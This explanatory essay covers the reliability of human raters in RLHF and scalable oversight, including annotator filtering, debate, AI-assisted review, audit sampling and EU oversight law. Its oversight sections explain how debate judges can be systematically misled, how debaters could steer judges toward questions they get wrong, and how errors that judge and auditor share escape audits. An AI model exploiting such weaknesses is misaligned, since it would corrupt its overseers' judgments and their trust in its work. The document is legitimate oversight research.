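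The filters failed partly because they were designed to catch the wrong kind of spammer. Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than answer at random. A spammer who repeats a popular answer is likely to pass. On a pair that splits honest annotators 60–40, someone who always gives the majority's answer agrees with an honest annotator 60% of the time, while two honest annotators agree with each other only 52% of the time, so a filter based on agreement would remove the honest annotator first.

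Statistical models that estimate each person's carefulness can make the same mistake. Suppose a careful annotator belongs to a group that disagrees with the majority on 30% of pairs. She matches the majority on 70%, as would someone who judges properly on 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest. A model that assumes one right answer per pair would estimate that she guesses on most pairs.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tried to fix this with a model that allows each group of annotators its own right answer. In simulations with a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, its estimates of annotators' carefulness correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used model that assumes a single right answer. But the simulated annotators fitted the new model's assumptions, because everyone in a group held the same opinion. The method also requires the developer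 to know which groups matter, and two annotators of the same age and politics may still disagree about whether a summary should be complete or accurate.

Filtering can also bias the data in one direction. Leaving out the least consistent raters flipped 18.6% of the harm verdicts that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, and the flips were not random. Raters in the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, on a 100-point scale, so a developer who kept only those raters would train a stricter model.

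Whether that model would be better depends on what the researchers meant by consistency. They measured how much a person's ratings varied within one theme relative to how much they varied overall, not whether the person gave the same prompt the same rating twice. A rater who calls every question about hacking very harmful would count as consistent, while one who reads more closely and rates a security researcher's question differently from a thief's might count as inconsistent.

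Ghafouri and colleagues also drew samples of five raters, as a small project might. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. Verdicts from so few people depend heavily on who takes part. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves a reward model, and they advise looking at people's answers before excluding anyone.

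Researchers can filter answer pairs in addition to filtering annotators. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its model only on the 291 pairs where someone had called an answer "much better", because people repeated those choices more reliably. This is a reasonable way to learn what users strongly want. However, a reward model that never sees a weak preference has little chance to learn when the gap between two answers' scores should be small, and its accuracy on clear pairs won't reveal this.

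Developers can check a filter for selection effects only if they keep the labels it removes. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and could use just two, partly because few researchers had kept and published the spammers' answers.

### Shifts that affect the whole team

Agreement checks can't detect effects of stress that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that looks for them. Suppose raters give 20% of the labels under stress, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. The overall share of labels favoring that kind of answer then rises by three percentage points. If the share was 50% before, the reward gap rises from zero to 0.12.

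If raters who share an office or a vendor judge alike, the developer gets less information from each rater. With a correlation of 0.10 within groups, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators or the effect of strain on their choices.

The proposed audit looks for sudden changes in label shares around events such as a new rubric or vendor policy, and for gradual drift within a working session. The researchers say their hypothesis would be weaker if the shares stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and rubric. Developers could look for the effects of a new check in the same way if they record when it began and who worked under it. A sudden change on that date wouldn't show whether annotators had become more careful, more compliant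 or more anxious, so developers would also need the comparisons of clear and contested pairs.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest looking for traces of strain in finished chatbots. They predict that strained raters would reward answers that immediately validate a distressed user and delay practical advice. Their planned pilot would measure this pattern at three stages in the training of a public model, Tulu 3 8B. But GPT-4o, not people, rated the newly generated answers used for that model's preference training. The researchers acknowledge that the pilot could therefore test whether the measurements work, but not whether strain affects human raters.

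### When conformity is what the developer wants

A developer might reply that annotators who conform are doing their job. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) supports this view for projects it calls prescriptive, in which annotators apply one belief specified in written guidelines. Disagreement in such a project means that annotators have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate.

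For the wedding summaries, OpenAI's instructions rank the essence of a post above accuracy. If that rule makes summary A the correct choice, then ideally 100% of the labels would favor A, and a check that raises the share from 60% to 80% has improved them.

But guidelines often don't determine which answer is better. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to judge pairs of answers from two safety datasets against 21 principles, one at a time. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. For example, one principle may favor "Take an aspirin" because it is more helpful, while another favors "See a doctor" because it refers the user to an expert. On the remaining pairs, the principles either agreed or favored neither answer.

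The defence is strongest where the principles agree, and the researchers found that the labels in those cases could be much better. Human labels went against the agreed answer in 28.9% of such cases in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. In the other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the rate was between 14% and 20%, depending on what annotators had judged.

Those rates overstate how often annotators broke the rules, because nobody had given them these 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what was helpful or harmful. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 contradicted its agreed answers in 7% to 16% of cases.

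When principles conflict or favor neither answer, a further judgment is needed. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points out that this judgment may come from the annotator, the instructions, a tie-breaking rule or the way the developer combines votes, and that the final label doesn't show which. The argument is philosophical, but it applies to audits. If a reviewer always favors "See a doctor" and marks down anyone who disagrees, annotators will learn to choose it. The data will then seem to follow the guidelines, even though the guidelines don't specify which principle should take priority.

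A developer can test for this by giving the same pairs to new annotators who have read the guidelines but never had feedback from the reviewers. If 80% of the new annotators also choose A, the guidelines probably explain the audited labels. If only 60% do, the experienced annotators have learned something from the reviewers that isn't in the guidelines. It may be a sensible interpretation, in which case the developer should write it down as a rule and give it to another new group. If that group still chooses A much less often, the written rule doesn't capture what the reviewers are rewarding.

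Knowing which guideline each label rests on would also help, but annotators usually don't record this. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that they report the guideline along with the label, but warns that they may choose the label first and then find a guideline to fit it. Wu's results suggest that they could do this easily. The form could therefore ask for the guideline before the label, and include the option "The guidelines don't settle this pair."

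When many annotators pick that option, the developer can add a rule and have people judge the pair again, or leave the guidelines alone and keep the split. A new rule gives annotators a shared written standard to follow. If the developer keeps the split, reviewers shouldn't mark either choice wrong, and a 60–40 vote should lead the reward model to score the two responses about 0.41 apart.

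## Using checked human judges to oversee AI systems

An annotator can usually read two chatbot answers and decide which she prefers. Judging becomes harder when the AI system is better at the subject than she is, or when its work would take her weeks to check. Researchers call the problem of rewarding such systems correctly "scalable oversight". Most proposed solutions still rely on human judgment at some point, and a developer can recheck only a sample of those judgments, so it has to make assumptions about the rest.

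Irving and Askell (2019) pointed out early on, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, that people's biases and limited reasoning could spoil an AI system's training even if the machine learning worked perfectly, and that only experiments on people could show how serious the problem was.

### Debate between AI systems

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge picks the winner. In one of Irving and Askell's examples, the question is where to go on vacation. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and the first has no further objection. The judge can now choose Bali, although she might never have thought of the passport herself. Training then rewards the system that argued for Bali.

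Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who drops a bias once someone points it out could reach better answers through debate than alone. But if she welcomes any argument that supports her bias, training will reward the systems for giving her more such arguments. They suspected that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, but called this an intuition.

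Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem to note that adding judges doesn't necessarily help. If each of 11 judges independently has a 60% chance of picking the true answer, the majority picks it 75% of the time. With 101 judges, it does so 98% of the time. But if each judge has only a 40% chance, perhaps because the false answer appeals to a common prejudice, the majority is right 25% of the time with 11 judges and 2% of the time with 101.

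*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to train an AI research agent. In this plan, a model that simulates human judges decides who wins each debate. The developer therefore has to show that people make few systematic errors and that the simulation rarely differs from their judgments. For example, if people get 4% of questions wrong and the simulation differs from them on 3%, the simulation could be wrong on up to 7%.

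As with preference labels, random errors matter less than repeated ones, because they tend to cancel out over many debates. But if judges keep falling for the same false argument, training rewards that argument every time. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human judgments to be one of the hardest parts of their plan.

Debate relies on judges being about as accurate on unchecked questions as they were when tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains that this could be false because trained debaters may present judges with very different questions. Suppose judges get 2% of ordinary questions wrong, and all their errors lie in one tenth of those questions. If the debates draw evenly from that tenth alone, the judges will be wrong on 20% of the questions they see. More generally, if judges are wrong on a share ε of ordinary questions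 and the debates draw evenly on a share s of them, the error rate can be as high as ε/s.

A developer should therefore audit judges on a sample of the questions that come up in debates, and draw a new sample whenever further training changes the debaters. The developer can do this because it can see which questions its systems produce, but it still needs a way to find out the right answers.

The institute also proposes a debate rule that tolerates some errors. One system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may overwrite the judges' answers on up to a share ε of questions. If Alice can still win, her case doesn't depend on a small set of answers that the judges may have got wrong. The result assumes that both systems have unlimited computing power, and someone has to choose ε. A reader asked in the comments how anyone could measure ε without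 known answers. Someone replied with two suggestions: give some questions to teams of experts with more time, and raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. The second method would keep the system useful, but it wouldn't show how often the judges are wrong.

### Judging with an AI's help

In AI-assisted evaluation, another AI system helps the human judge, for instance by pointing out mistakes in an answer. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda lists as an open question whether people ignore such assistants or follow them uncritically. In human review of AI decisions, a person approves or rejects an AI's recommendation, such as a shortlist of job applicants. Both assume that people notice the AI's mistakes even in cases that nobody will re-judge.

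People often don't notice when an automated aid fails, according to an experiment in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew a flight simulator in which they had to respond to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The researchers warned this half that the aid could fail but the gauges never would.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the correct information was on the same screen. They didn't overtrust the aid in general, since they guessed it was right about 82% of the time and it was actually right 94% of the time.

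Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7 without it. An auditor checking a random sample of responses would have seen better work and might have missed that the students had become much worse at catching the aid's failures. A developer that wants to know whether reviewers catch an AI's mistakes has to separately score the cases where the AI is wrong.

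Holding people accountable has had mixed effects on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's recommendations without thinking. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work, including flight simulations by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which holding people responsible for overall performance or accurate decisions reduced this bias. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found no significant effect when they made professional pilots accountable. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to work carefully.

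*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a study of 52 students who did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers made accountable.

Kupfer and colleagues' experiment is closer to human review of AI decisions. Participants selected job applicants using a dashboard that showed an AI's recommendations. They checked more when told the system could make errors, but not when told they were responsible for the decision. Those who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. Shaw and colleagues' crowdworkers likewise ignored a general notice that someone would review their answers. Reviewers may already assume they are responsible, while a warning about errors gives them something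 to look for.

None of these experiments involved people comparing AI answers, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF annotators. They apply most closely to annotators who work with an AI assistant.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tried to reduce reliance on AI with money. Suppose a reviewer earns γ for a correct decision, loses β for a wrong one, and has an effort cost λ if she works out the answer herself. She would be right with probability P_H, and the AI is right with probability P_AI. Accepting the AI's answer pays at least as well as thinking when

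P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a judge earns 6 pence for each correct answer, faces no penalty for a wrong one, and values the effort of judging for herself at 0.6 pence. If she would be right 80% of the time, she does better by accepting the answers of any AI that is right more than 70% of the time, even if she knows her own judgment is better.

The researchers asked 180 people to identify distorted images. For each image, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they solved the image themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, plus 6 for solving an image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

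| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same pay either way | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus for solving any image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI but barely changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report that both changes in accuracy were statistically significant, but the gain from the targeted bonus was only 0.09 standard deviations, which is normally far too small to distinguish from chance in groups of 60. A more promising but still uncertain result is that the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images where people tend to do better than the AI.

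Some participants chose to solve an image themselves and then entered the same answer as the AI. The rate of these matching answers was 45.4% when every image carried a bonus and 17.3% when none did. Not all of this was copying, since someone who looks carefully will often agree with a correct AI, but one participant admitted choosing to solve images just for the bonus even when the AI was right. The experiment tested rewards, not audits, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't judge reviewers by how often they record a decision as their own.

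### How many approvals to re-judge

Suppose reviewers have approved 10,000 AI decisions, 10 of them wrongly, and an auditor re-judges a random 2%. Each wrong approval has a 98% chance of escaping the sample. If the auditor recognizes every error she sees, the chance that she catches at least one is

1 − 0.98^10 = 18%

For a 95% chance, she has to re-judge about 26% of the approvals, or 2,600, because (1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05.

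| Wrong approvals | Chance of catching at least one by re-judging 2% | Share to re-judge for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 95% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 87% | 3.0% |

The total number of approvals hardly affects these percentages, but it does affect the workload. Re-judging 26% means 260 cases out of 1,000, or 26,000 out of 100,000. An auditor who re-judges 26% of the approvals will still miss most of the 10 wrong ones, finding 2.6 on average, so she should use any error she finds to search for similar cases.

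An audit that finds no errors can still miss many. If 150 of the 10,000 approvals were wrong, an auditor who re-judged a random sample of 200 would find none of the errors about 5% of the time.

Auditing the riskiest approvals can greatly improve the chance of catching an error. Suppose a developer can identify 1,000 risky approvals that contain eight of the 10 errors. If the auditor spends all 200 re-judgments on those, her chance of catching at least one error rises from 18% to 83%. But she will never find the other two errors, or discover if the developer was wrong about which cases were risky, so it makes sense to keep part of the sample random.

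All of this assumes that reviewers don't know which approvals the auditor will pick.

### Errors that judge and auditor share

An auditor doesn't recognize every error. If she has a 50% chance of noticing each wrong approval she re-judges, then re-judging 2% of the approvals gives her just under a 10% chance of catching at least one of the 10 wrong approvals, down from 18%. For a 95% chance, she would have to re-judge 52% of the approvals instead of 26%.

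If a reviewer misses errors through inattention, an auditor will probably notice some of them. But suppose she judges 10,000 cases and wrongly approves 10, six of them because of a belief that every available auditor shares. Even if the auditors re-judge all 10,000 cases, they will find only the other four errors.

Checks reduce carelessness much better than they correct mistaken beliefs. Imagine a reviewer who is careless on 5% of cases and holds a false belief that leads to mistakes on another 5%. Her auditor is careful but holds the same belief. The auditor finds an error rate of 5%, although the true rate is 10%. If the reviewer then becomes perfectly careful, the auditor finds no errors, but the reviewer is still wrong on 5% of cases. More audits would only make people more confident in the false belief.

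Irving and Askell describe an informal debate they held between two people about a question in theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. The layperson who had been present throughout picked the dishonest debater because they misunderstood the question. Another layperson with the same misunderstanding would have confirmed the verdict. The honest debater hadn't known what the judge was thinking, so had never corrected the misunderstanding. In a second debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions.

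Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect such errors to be common in AI safety research, where many tasks have no clear criteria and human judgment is systematically flawed. They argue that the results will contain undetected errors even if the AI systems aren't trying to mislead anyone. They also point out that debate and similar methods lack a good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence. For example, if five judges learned the same mistaken rule from one manual, their judgments may count as five votes even though together they provide little more evidence than one.

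An AI assistant can also lead a reviewer and an auditor to make the same errors. If both use the same assistant, and the auditor follows its wrong advice about 65% of the time, as Skitka's students did, she will recognize only about a third of the errors it caused. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 10 such errors, she would have to re-judge about 74% of the approvals. Auditors should therefore reach their own verdict before they see the assistant's advice.

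A developer needs another source of truth to find errors that all judges share, because re-judging would miss them. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing human judgments with known answers in fields such as mathematics. Irving and Askell suggest having two experts debate in front of a lay judge, on questions whose answers the experts agree on. Both approaches assume that people judge other subjects about as well as the ones they were tested on, but someone who can follow a proof may still judge a research plan poorly.

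### When experts disagree

On some subjects, even experts don't agree on the answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals. For this test, 10 safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before these discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement was no higher after discussion, at 49%. But it was 68% when the researcher whose preference served as the standard reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in only 65 of the 353 post-discussion comparisons.

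The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a single researcher with strong confidence had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers match these labels 77% of the time, based on scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the original scorer. An auditor also shouldn't discuss a case with the judge being checked, because they may then agree only because one persuaded the other.

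The 77% measures agreement with a label that is itself one expert's opinion, so the remaining 23% isn't an expert error rate. The same problem affects re-judging approvals. If equally good experts disagreed on 23% of approvals, an auditor who re-judged 200 would report about 46 disagreements, but in the example of 10 wrong approvals in 10,000, that sample would contain only 0.2 real errors on average.

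The recorded discussions suggest a way to sort such disagreements. Some researchers had misread a proposal, while others disagreed about how well a technique would work. An auditor can settle a misreading by pointing to the text, and can fairly count it as an error. A disagreement about how well a technique would work may have no answer until somebody does the research, so the developer should treat it like a contested pair.

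UK AISI suggests testing whether training improves when confident judges are given more weight. The results from *TASTE* offer some support for this idea, but confidence was a much better guide after discussion than before it. Before discussion, others agreed with even strongly confident researchers only 59% of the time.

### What European law asks of human overseers

Under Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people generally have the right not to face a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the rejection of a job application, if it is based solely on automated processing. Kupfer and colleagues argue that a human reviewer has to assess the case actively rather than passively approve the decision.

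The EU's AI Act of 2024 has more detailed rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in recruitment. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article expressly requires anyone to measure how often those people catch the system's mistakes.

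For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A second person will often catch a careless mistake, but the same lookalike may fool both people.

Even if nobody requires it, an employer can test its reviewers by mixing fictional applications into the queue, each with a wrong recommendation from the AI, and counting how many of those recommendations the reviewers reject. Because the applicants don't exist, nobody loses a job if a reviewer misses an error. As with hidden repeats, 20 or so tests are too few to judge one reviewer, so the employer should pool the results across a team. It should also keep the planted errors rare and withhold the results until the test is over, because gold questions can change what reviewers expect.
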